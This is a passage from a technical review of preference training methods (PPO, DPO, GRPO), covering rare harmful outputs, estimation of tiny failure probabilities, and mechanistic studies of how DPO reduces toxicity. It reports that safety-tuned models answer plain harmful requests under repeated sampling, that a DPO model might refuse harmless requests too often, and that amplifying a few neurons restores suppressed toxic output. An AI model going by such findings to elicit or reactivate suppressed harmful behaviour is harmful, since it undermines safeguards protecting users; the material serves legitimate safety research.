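The reward threshold is also an imperfect measure of harm. Zhao and colleagues set it low enough to exclude most irrelevant or nonsensical text, so it misses some harmful responses. The same reward model guided the training and judged the results, so if it overrated a harmful response, training would not discourage that response and the evaluation would not count it as harmful. On ordinary questions, the proposal tended to produce nonsense instead of harmful text. Responses were limited to 20 tokens, which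 is very short. When the trained SmolLM was asked how to steal a friend's car, its output called this a fascinating question, included a disclaimer about being a conversational AI without personal experiences, and reached the limit before giving or refusing an answer.

RePULSe's advantage also depends on training for long enough. With weaker KL penalties, which slow convergence, it beat the other methods when all of them made two passes over the prompts. But it remained far behind those methods when they made four passes, which used the same number of samples as RePULSe's two. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search for bad outputs to be harder with a well-trained starting model, because the proposal would have fewer of them to learn from. They ran no DPO baseline, so the results don't show whether DPO leaves more rare failures than PPO does.

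### Whether fewer rare failures must cost average reward

With a KL penalty, the RLHF optimum gives every response some probability, so a policy with fewer bad outputs than the optimum must have a lower return. Zhao and colleagues make this argument but don't calculate the reduction in return, which is small. If the optimum gives bad outputs a total probability p, removing them and rescaling the rest lowers the return by −β ln(1 − p), or about βp when p is small. With a KL coefficient β of 2, the reduction is about 0.006 for a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 and 0.000002 for a rate of one in a million. Rewards usually range from −10 to 10.

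A noticeable loss of return near the optimum must therefore have another cause. The network may be unable to remove the bad outputs without changing good ones, or training against the bad outputs may have side effects. Better training methods could reduce these losses, whereas the loss from the objective itself is negligible for rare outputs.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Developers also need to know whether training has made a rare failure rare enough. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably estimating a probability around 10⁻⁵ may take about a million samples. Even a million samples would contain only about ten instances of the failure, so the standard error would be roughly 30% of the estimate.

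In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a model produces a particular rare token when the prompt is random and the model always picks its most likely next token. They ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each combination of small transformer and prompt type, and found tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then tested methods that could run the model only 65,536 times per estimate.

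One approach was importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution where the event is common and then corrects for the change in distribution. If an event has a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the original distribution and 0.1 under the altered one, about 100 of 1,000 altered samples will contain it. If each of those samples is 100,000 times less likely under the original distribution, each counts as 0.00001. They add up to about 0.001, and dividing that by 1,000 gives the original probability of about 10⁻⁶.

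The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability from the model's internal activations, without finding a prompt that causes the event. One method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts, which turns n real activations into n² artificial ones.

Importance sampling was more accurate than activation-based estimation, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in the activation-based approach because some prompts that trigger failures may be practically impossible to find. A developer could also train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause failures and train the model on them. Training with activation-based estimates might reduce failures that such a search misses.

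Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, continued this work on transformers with only one, two or four layers, using single tokens as the events. They found that importance sampling often estimated zero probability for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of less rare steps, was often more accurate when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could be the better choice because of its upward bias.

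Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of rare responses to a fixed prompt without altering the model. Their method pauses generation partway through, copies the partial responses that seem to be heading toward the rare event, and drops some of the others. Suppose 2 of 100 partial responses seem to be heading toward a toxic response. The method might replace them with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. If five copies end in a toxic response and no other response does, the estimate is 0.002. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method chooses which responses to copy, although a poor choice makes it less precise.

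### What the estimates show about safety-tuned models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often models that developers had fine-tuned for safety answered 313 harmful requests. The requests contained no tricks to get around the models' training. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response, first when the model always chose its most likely token and then in 10,000 random samples:

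| Model | Most likely tokens | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A refusal on the first attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model will always refuse. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same score on single responses but differed by ten percentage points after repeated sampling.

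Errors by the judge model could inflate the right-hand column. If the judge wrongly called 1 in 10,000 safe responses harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful response even from a perfectly safe model. If the judge's error rate were the same for every model and request, it could be at most about 2 in 100,000, because a higher rate would have produced more apparent failures for Olmo. At that rate, errors could account for at most about 18 percentage points in the other rows, but the judge may make more mistakes with some models than with others.

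Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 samples every time. They sampled from an unsafe version of each model, which they created by shifting its internal activations. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what happens when many people phrase the same request in their own words.

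Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this variation by forecasting the most dangerous query in a large set from a much smaller one. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities. The curve assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example with a factor of 0.7, the forecast would be:

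| Number of queries | −ln of the highest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.000000002 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 0.0000008 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 0.00006 |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 |

They tested this on 2024 Claude models with queries about how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

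Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the instructions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The forecasts assume that queries after release resemble the test queries, but attackers can change their queries in response to a model's answers.

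None of these measurements isolates how much preference training contributed to making harmful outputs rare, because the models also went through other kinds of training.

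## Comparisons of PPO, DPO and GRPO under offline and online training

Researchers have used two designs to test what each kind of preference training adds to the same starting model. In one, they change the algorithm, usually from DPO to PPO, and keep the preference labels the same. In the other, they keep the loss the same and change only the source of the training responses. The first design can show which method scores better but not why, because PPO and DPO also differ in the source of their training responses.

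### Changing the algorithm on the same preference data

In 2024, Xu and colleagues ran one of the first large comparisons of DPO and PPO. They trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF and scored the trained models' responses with a reward model not used in training. They also tested iterative DPO. In each round, the latest model generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and the model trained on them becomes the reference model for the next round.

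| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 |
| DPO | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 |
| PPO | 0.718 |

Iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO beat DPO in 42% of cases, lost in 30%, and tied in the rest. PPO beat iterative DPO in 36% of cases and lost in 28%.

Their second dataset, SafeRLHF, is closer to the question of suppression, because it marks each response as safe or unsafe. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Separate evaluation models then judged what the trained models wrote. Helpfulness in the table is relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's creators had released:

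| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| As above, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| As above, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

With the same starting model, 44.6% of responses were unsafe after DPO training and 0.5% after PPO training. The table rows between these two results all use the ordinary DPO loss, so most of DPO's initial failure came from its data. Removing pairs in which both responses had the same safety label helped a lot. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that training on pairs of refusals can make refusals less likely.

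Xu and colleagues found the largest differences in programming, but the methods used different feedback on those tasks. PPO rewarded the model when a program passed its tests, whereas DPO trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, CodeLlama-34B solved 15.2% after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO. The DPO model produced many meaningless snippets.

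PPO needed careful tuning to get these results. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, the SFT model solved 38.6% and PPO with a batch size of 64 solved 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, using larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised PPO's score to 44.4%. Iterative DPO solved 34.2%, which is more than PPO solved before these changes but less than it solved after them.

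A broader comparison from the same year found a much smaller difference. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and trained it with both methods on five preference datasets. PPO's reward model learned from exactly the pairs that DPO used. The table gives the average over 11 benchmarks, and the score on the safety benchmarks alone:

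| Dataset | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered far more, since DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

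PPO's safety scores were 2.3 points higher than DPO's on average, but the lead came from Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers who labelled Chatbot Arena tended to prefer more toxic responses. That would explain why training on it with either method made the model less safe than the SFT model, which scored 91.8. PPO reduced safety less, possibly just because it followed the preference labels less closely.

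They also varied the reward model, which Xu and colleagues had not studied. They used two sizes, and trained each size either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of datasets. RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks pairs correctly. "Best of 16" is the improvement in benchmark scores when the reward model picks one of 16 responses from the SFT model:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO |
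|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. The larger UltraFeedback model raised the average by only 0.6 points, mostly through higher scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

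With Llama 3 8B as the base model, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with an 8B reward model averaged 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model averaged 65.8. Adding more mathematics and coding prompts to the run with the 70B reward model lowered its average to 58.9, a drop about four times as large as PPO's best gain over DPO.

### Keeping the loss and changing the responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both regimes. Their procedure made the two runs depend on the same labels:

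1. A preference model with 11 billion parameters, standing in for human judges, relabelled the pairs in four public datasets.
2. The offline run trained a policy on these pairs.
3. For the online run, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs. It then labelled new pairs that the policy wrote during training.
4. The 11-billion-parameter model compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed, strong policy.

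Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model, so that a method couldn't look better just because it had moved further from that model. At the same divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and they reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The gap was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Both kinds of policy got worse once they had moved too far from the SFT model. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues varied the settings of those runs but used one fixed setting for the online ones.

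They then tested five possible reasons for the gap, beginning with coverage. An online run sees a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To match that range offline, they saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, because each update is the same. Training on them in random order did little better than training on the ordinary dataset, except on Chatbot Arena. The pairs, labels and loss were the same in both orders, so coverage can't be the whole explanation. Light shuffling didn't hurt performance, which suggests that the responses need to come from a recent policy but not necessarily the latest one.

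Response quality didn't explain the gap between online and offline training either. The final online policy wrote much better responses than those in the original dataset, yet offline training on pairs of these responses improved the SFT model only slightly. Datasets worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, which is the starting point for training.

Another possibility was that preference models judge responses better than policies do. A policy can rank responses by its implicit reward, and offline policies ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly this way. Online policies ranked slightly under 50% correctly, about the same as guessing, although they wrote better responses. The small preference models were more accurate than either. But among the offline runs, policies that ranked pairs more accurately didn't write better responses.

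This is direct evidence that the margin on a fixed dataset can predict behaviour poorly. Only the offline policies had learned to separate the two responses in each pair. The dataset's preferred responses became less likely in all the runs, and the drop was largest in the offline ones.

To test whether the paired loss was the cause, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the winner of each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, but shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training. One possible reason is that imitation never pushes a response down. After shuffling, many dispreferred responses come from a policy quite different from the current one, and pushing down responses that are already unlikely causes squeezing. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because IPO also differs from imitation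 in having a reference model and a target margin.

The last possible explanation for the gap was model size. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters, and increasing this to 3 billion and 11 billion narrowed the gap slowly but didn't close it. All of these were T5 models, an older family, and Tang and colleagues caution that they didn't test the strongest models available even in 2024.

In the same year, Tajwar and colleagues studied when it helps to use on-policy responses and to lower the probability of dispreferred responses (the "negative gradient"). According to Ivison and colleagues, they found that both matter most when the best responses are far from what the starting model usually writes. Tang and colleagues add that online training did not clearly help when the highest-reward responses were within the range of the offline data.

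Suppose a model writes summaries of 40 to 60 words and the reward is highest at 10 words. In every pair from an offline dataset of its summaries, the shorter one would be preferred, but no pair would contain a 10-word summary. Online training can shift the model towards 40-word summaries, compare the 35-word summaries it then starts to produce, and continue towards 10. If the best length were 45 words, the offline dataset would already contain good examples, and new responses would add little.

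### Why a reward model trained on the same pairs can help

In both designs, the reward model learns from the same labels as offline DPO, so its labels on new responses add no new information about what people prefer. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, therefore ask why training a reward model first should help at all.

In the ideal case where the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards and training is exact, RLHF and offline training provably have the same solutions. Unlike the equivalence theorem discussed earlier, this result doesn't require unlimited labels or full coverage.

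The simplest version has no reference model and rewards the policy for spreading out its probability. Suppose that offline training would find the policy p. The reward that best fits the labels is then r(y) = ln p(y), and reinforcement learning maximises:

Σ π(y) ln p(y) − Σ π(y) ln π(y) = −KL(π ‖ p)

This is highest when π equals p, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that offline training already found. With a reference model, the result also requires a policy that can represent the ideal solution. If several solutions fit the labels equally well, the theorem doesn't guarantee that two actual runs will reach the same one.

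Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings offline and online. The offline run used the human preference pairs. For the online run, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The reward model had the same starting point and training data as the offline policy, with one extra layer to produce a score. GPT-4o judged the results, and the online policies' win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same with less preference data.

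Here, "online" means that the policy generates one batch of responses at the start of the run, rather than new ones at every step. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of training a model on a fixed set of its own responses, labeled by a reward model.

Training length, regularisation and the amount of data don't explain the online run's advantage. Both runs had the same number of training steps and used the same loss and the same β. Generating responses to additional prompts nearly tripled the online data but hardly raised the win rate.

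Swamy and colleagues propose instead that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning needs to consider only policies that are best under some simple rule, while offline DPO has to search among all policies. This resembles Shi and colleagues' example of a reward that depends on only a few features. As further evidence, a reward model with a separate output layer predicted held-out preferences better than one built from a policy's log-probabilities, although both started from the same model and used the same data.

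The explanation predicts that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, so that writing becomes almost as simple as judging. Online training then raised the win rate by about one point at most.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order. Judging now requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it could simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement.

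Both results agree with the prediction, but other explanations would predict them too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so a dataset leaves fewer of them out, and coverage theory would therefore also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have failed to learn the measure, and then its labels wouldn't have helped any policy. The experiments support the hypothesis but don't rule out coverage as part of the cause.

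### From offline to online with DPO and GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues compared GRPO at s = 1 with DPO at several values of s, where s is the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used two kinds of task.

The mathematics problems came from the NuminaMath collection and had known answers, and a program checked each response. Each DPO pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect response, chosen at random from the model's responses to the problem. If the responses to a problem were all correct or all wrong, the problem was not used for DPO and provided no training signal for GRPO.

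The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, offline DPO achieved 56% of the gain from online DPO. Refreshing the model that generates responses every 100 updates recovered the rest, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm. Infrequent refreshes also make training more efficient, because many machines can generate responses in parallel between them.

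The differences among the last four rows are small. The reported errors are 1.1 to 1.6 points on Math500 and about 5 on AMC23. These errors come from testing each model 50 times, not from repeating the training, so they probably understate the uncertainty about each method.

The offline run in this experiment also used responses from the starting model, so it resembles the run that Swamy and colleagues call online, and the further gain from 53.7 to 58.7 comes from refreshing the responses as the policy changes. The experiments also differ in that checking a new mathematics answer adds information, whereas scoring a new summary with a reward model doesn't.

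However, some of the gain from semi-online and online DPO on mathematics may come from a change in the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues replaced the reference model at each refresh in those runs but kept the original one in the offline run. They replaced it because online DPO with a fixed reference model was more likely to collapse into very short responses. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct, and an unstable run could exaggerate the resulting preference for short answers.

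For instruction following, all the DPO runs kept the original reference model and the same β, so this comparison isolates the refreshing of the responses better. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and a public reward model scored the responses. DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a pair, while GRPO used the scores directly. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the trained models on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, and on Arena-Hard:

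| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

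Refreshing the responses mattered even more here. With GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO gained 7.4 points on AlpacaEval and online DPO gained 30.8. Training with s = 100 was too unstable to use. The runs used only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so 100 updates covered every prompt about three times with old responses.

These scores may overstate the improvement in quality because the reward model favoured long responses, and responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints using a reward corrected for length, which should limit the problem but may not remove it.

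In the mathematics experiments, they also tested several changes to the losses. Adding a term for the likelihood of the preferred response, which others had used to counter displacement, didn't help. They explain that the log-probabilities of preferred responses didn't fall much in these runs, so there was little displacement to prevent. Training on all pairs of correct and incorrect responses, or on a combination of the DPO and GRPO losses, also made no substantial difference.

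The choice of reward mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Online DPO on mathematics raised the starting model's Math500 score from 47.4 to 58.7, while online DPO on WildChat lowered it to 35.0. DPO and GRPO differed by only 0.6 points on Math500 when both trained on mathematics. Training on both tasks together gave 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge, about as good as training on each task separately.

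### Why online DPO and GRPO can be nearly the same update

The close scores in mathematics are less surprising once one writes out the two updates. Suppose the model writes N responses to a problem and c of them are correct. Lanchantin and colleagues' version of GRPO doesn't divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, so each correct response has an advantage of 1 − c/N, and each wrong one has −c/N. Adding up all the responses gives:

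GRPO update ∝ [c(N − c)/N] × (average gradient of correct responses − average gradient of wrong ones)

Here, "gradient" means the gradient of a response's log-probability. The clipping has no effect because the program makes only one update before it samples again.

In the online DPO runs on mathematics, the reference model was always a copy of the current policy. The margin's growth m is therefore zero at every step, and the logistic weight stays at 0.5. Since DPO picks one correct and one wrong response at random, its update is on average:

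DPO update ∝ (β/2) × (average gradient of correct responses − average gradient of wrong ones)

The DPO and GRPO updates point in the same direction for any single problem, but they weight problems differently. With eight responses per problem, GRPO's weighting factor is 2 when four are correct and 0.875 when only one is, so problems of medium difficulty get the most weight. DPO gives equal weight to every problem that has both correct and incorrect responses. DPO's update is also noisier because it uses two responses instead of eight. GRPO has a small KL penalty that DPO lacks.

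The calculation doesn't apply to instruction following, where the reference model stayed fixed, so the logistic weight shrank as the margin grew, and where DPO ignored every response except the best and the worst. The scores also differed more, with online DPO 7.9 points ahead of GRPO on AlpacaEval when GPT-4-1106 was the judge. So "online DPO performs like GRPO" is best understood as a claim about particular versions of the two methods, and replacing the reference model at every step is one of the choices that makes them more alike.

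### Whether similar scores mean similar models

The Math500 scores measure average accuracy, which can be the same for models with very different distributions over responses. For example, one model might always solve 58% of the problems and never solve the rest, while another solves each problem 58% of the time. Both average 58%, but with eight attempts per problem, the first still solves 58% and the second solves 99.9%.

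The instruction-following results weakly suggest that the online DPO and GRPO models did differ. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 5.1 points higher than GRPO with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but GRPO scored 3.9 points higher with GPT-4o as the judge. If the two models had written nearly the same responses, we wouldn't expect the choice of judge to change which one scored higher. The earlier endpoint probing experiments also showed that upward and downward pushes play different roles in DPO than in PPO and GRPO.

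Comparing the models' KL divergence from the reference model would be more informative than comparing scores. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline IPO this way and found that the policies had different win rates even at the same divergence. Equal divergence doesn't imply equal distributions, because a policy can move the same distance toward better responses or toward worse ones. Lanchantin and colleagues report no KL divergences for their trained models. Their KL coefficients were 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO in mathematics, and 0.01 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO in instruction following, so the models may not have ended equally far from where they started.

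The researchers measured diversity as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. In mathematics, entropy fell substantially during both online DPO and GRPO. It didn't appear to fall during offline DPO, but they computed it on the training responses, which in that run came from the starting model, so they could have missed a loss of diversity in the offline policy. Entropy fell less in instruction following than in mathematics. Adding a reward for high entropy to the DPO loss didn't reliably keep entropy stable.

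Two models can show a similar fall in entropy but become more certain of different things. For example, Ivison and colleagues found that their PPO models were far more likely than their DPO models to write out their reasoning step by step when answering mathematics problems, even without examples of such reasoning in the prompt. This difference was not visible in the models' average benchmark scores, which were less than a point apart.

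The SafeRLHF experiment from 2024 is still the closest comparison for undesired outputs. After four rounds of iterative DPO, the evaluation model judged 0.1% of responses unsafe, compared with 0.5% after PPO. Yet the PPO model scored 4.65 points higher on helpfulness, so the two methods had shifted probability from unsafe responses to different kinds of response. The DPO model would score this way if it refused too many harmless requests, but the scores alone don't show whether it did. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test for harmful outputs, and Zhao and colleagues' measurements of rare failures included PPO but not DPO.

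The most direct test would be the KL divergence between two trained models. A researcher could estimate it twice, once with responses from the DPO model and once with responses from the GRPO model. Suppose the DPO model solves a problem by algebra 90% of the time and by trial and error 10% of the time, and the GRPO model does the reverse. If both approaches always give the right answer, the models have the same accuracy, but the divergence between them is at least 1.76 nats. None of the five papers compared here reports this divergence among its main results.

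## Studies of weights and activations

Two models can each assign a harmful response a probability of one in a billion for different reasons. One may never have learned the content, while the other may have learned it but almost never produce it. Telling them apart requires looking at their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and their activations (the numbers the network computes from a given text). The RLHF and DPO objectives depend only on the probabilities of responses, so if those are the same, a model that has lost an ability scores no better than one that leaves it unused.

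### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave one of the first detailed accounts of what DPO changes inside a model. They studied GPT-2 Medium, which represents each position in a text as a list of 1,024 numbers, the residual stream. Each of its 24 layers adds to this list, and the final version determines the scores of the next token. Part of what a layer adds comes from its 4,096 neurons. Neuron i has two vectors of weights, a key k_i and a value v_i. If x is the residual stream, the neuron adds:

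m_i v_i, where m_i = GeLU(x · k_i)

The number m_i is the neuron's activation. The GeLU function leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into small negative numbers. The key determines how active the neuron is, and the value determines which tokens the neuron makes more likely.

To find neurons that promote toxic words, "A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the last layer's residual stream, on about 560,000 online comments. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe is itself a vector, so the paper selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to it in direction. The top-ranked vectors raised the scores of swear words and insults, and one raised the scores of "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". On prompts chosen to elicit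 toxic text, subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score of GPT-2's output from 0.453 to 0.305.

They then trained GPT-2 with DPO on continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own most likely text. For the dispreferred one, they used the probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text. Training converged after about 6,000 of the 24,576 pairs, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208.

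Fine-tuning barely changed the weights. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, and the toxic value vectors were still there. But the toxic neurons activated less, because the residual stream reaching them had shifted in a consistent direction.

Lee and colleagues traced this shift to small changes in many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because most neurons are inactive on any given text. GeLU gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation, so what the neuron adds points opposite to its value vector. If 50,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each value vector by −0.001 along some direction, then each neuron adds 0.0001 more in that direction than before, and together they add 5 more.

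To test whether the toxic vectors could still produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten in the fine-tuned model. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about the same as the 0.453 measured before fine-tuning, with almost no change in how well the model predicted ordinary text.

This is good evidence that DPO left the ability to produce toxic text in place, but weaker evidence about how DPO reduced toxicity. Lee and colleagues describe the change as enlarging the region where the toxic neurons are active. In their formula, however, GeLU is positive exactly when its input is positive, so a larger key makes an active neuron about ten times as active but doesn't switch on an inactive one. That increase could produce toxic text even if DPO had worked in some other way.

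### Whether the toxic neurons explain the effect

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation more directly. They took each original model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, leaving everything else alone. If DPO works mainly by quieting these neurons, this change should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does. The technique is called activation patching. They scored toxicity with a different classifier, so GPT-2's starting score differs from the earlier one:

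| Model | Original | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models.

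The last column covers a much larger set of neurons. They measured how much each neuron's output pointed along a toxicity probe before and after DPO. This amount fell for 52–58% of neurons and rose for the rest. They sorted the neurons that showed a decrease into four groups, according to whether the value vector pointed with or against the probe and whether the activation was originally positive or negative. Lee and colleagues' toxic neurons belong to only one of these groups. In Llama, the four groups were about equal in size.

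Patching all four groups came close to DPO's effect or exceeded it. But this test leaves out the neurons that moved in the unhelpful direction, so patching should exceed DPO's effect if neurons are the whole explanation. In Llama and Gemma it fell slightly short, so changes elsewhere in the network, such as in the attention layers, may also matter, or the average activations may miss changes that depend on the prompt.

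Yang and colleagues also changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, without using any information from the DPO models. They moved each activation in whichever direction reduced the output along the probe. Toxicity fell at least as far as under DPO in all four models, but a measure of text quality fell too. Small changes spread across the network can thus reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, whether or not DPO makes the same changes.

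In both studies, DPO barely changes individual weights, but the many small changes add up. The studies differ on whether those changes work mainly by lowering the activations of a few toxic neurons or by making the combined output of all neurons less toxic. The patching results support the second explanation, especially in the larger models.

These studies also show why a correlation between activations and behaviour doesn't establish a cause. In GPT-2, the toxic neurons became less active as the output became less toxic, but DPO changed many other activations at the same time. When Yang and colleagues reproduced the change in those neurons alone, most of the toxicity remained. A probe is a classifier, and it can likewise find a pattern that the model doesn't use to choose words. Subtracting the probe's direction and measuring the output, as both groups did, is a better test of cause.

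Even interventions can mislead, because a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient to maintain it. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites work that located weights whose removal weakened a model's safety training. Keeping those weights fixed during later fine-tuning didn't preserve the model's safety.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) supports the idea that training adds to the model instead of deleting what was there. On text from an artificial grammar, fine-tuning changed a layer's weights mostly in the left null space of the original weights, which contains the output directions that the layer didn't previously use. These changes had their largest effect on unsafe inputs.

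These studies all concern toxicity or artificial tasks. Almost any model trained on web text can swear, and the ability probably depends on many parts of the network. A narrow piece of technical knowledge might be easier to erase, but these experiments don't test that.

### Where in a response the change falls

Training can make a whole response unlikely by changing only its beginning. If training lowers the log-probabilities of the first three tokens by 5 nats each, the response becomes about 3 million times less likely, even if the conditional probability of every later token stays the same.

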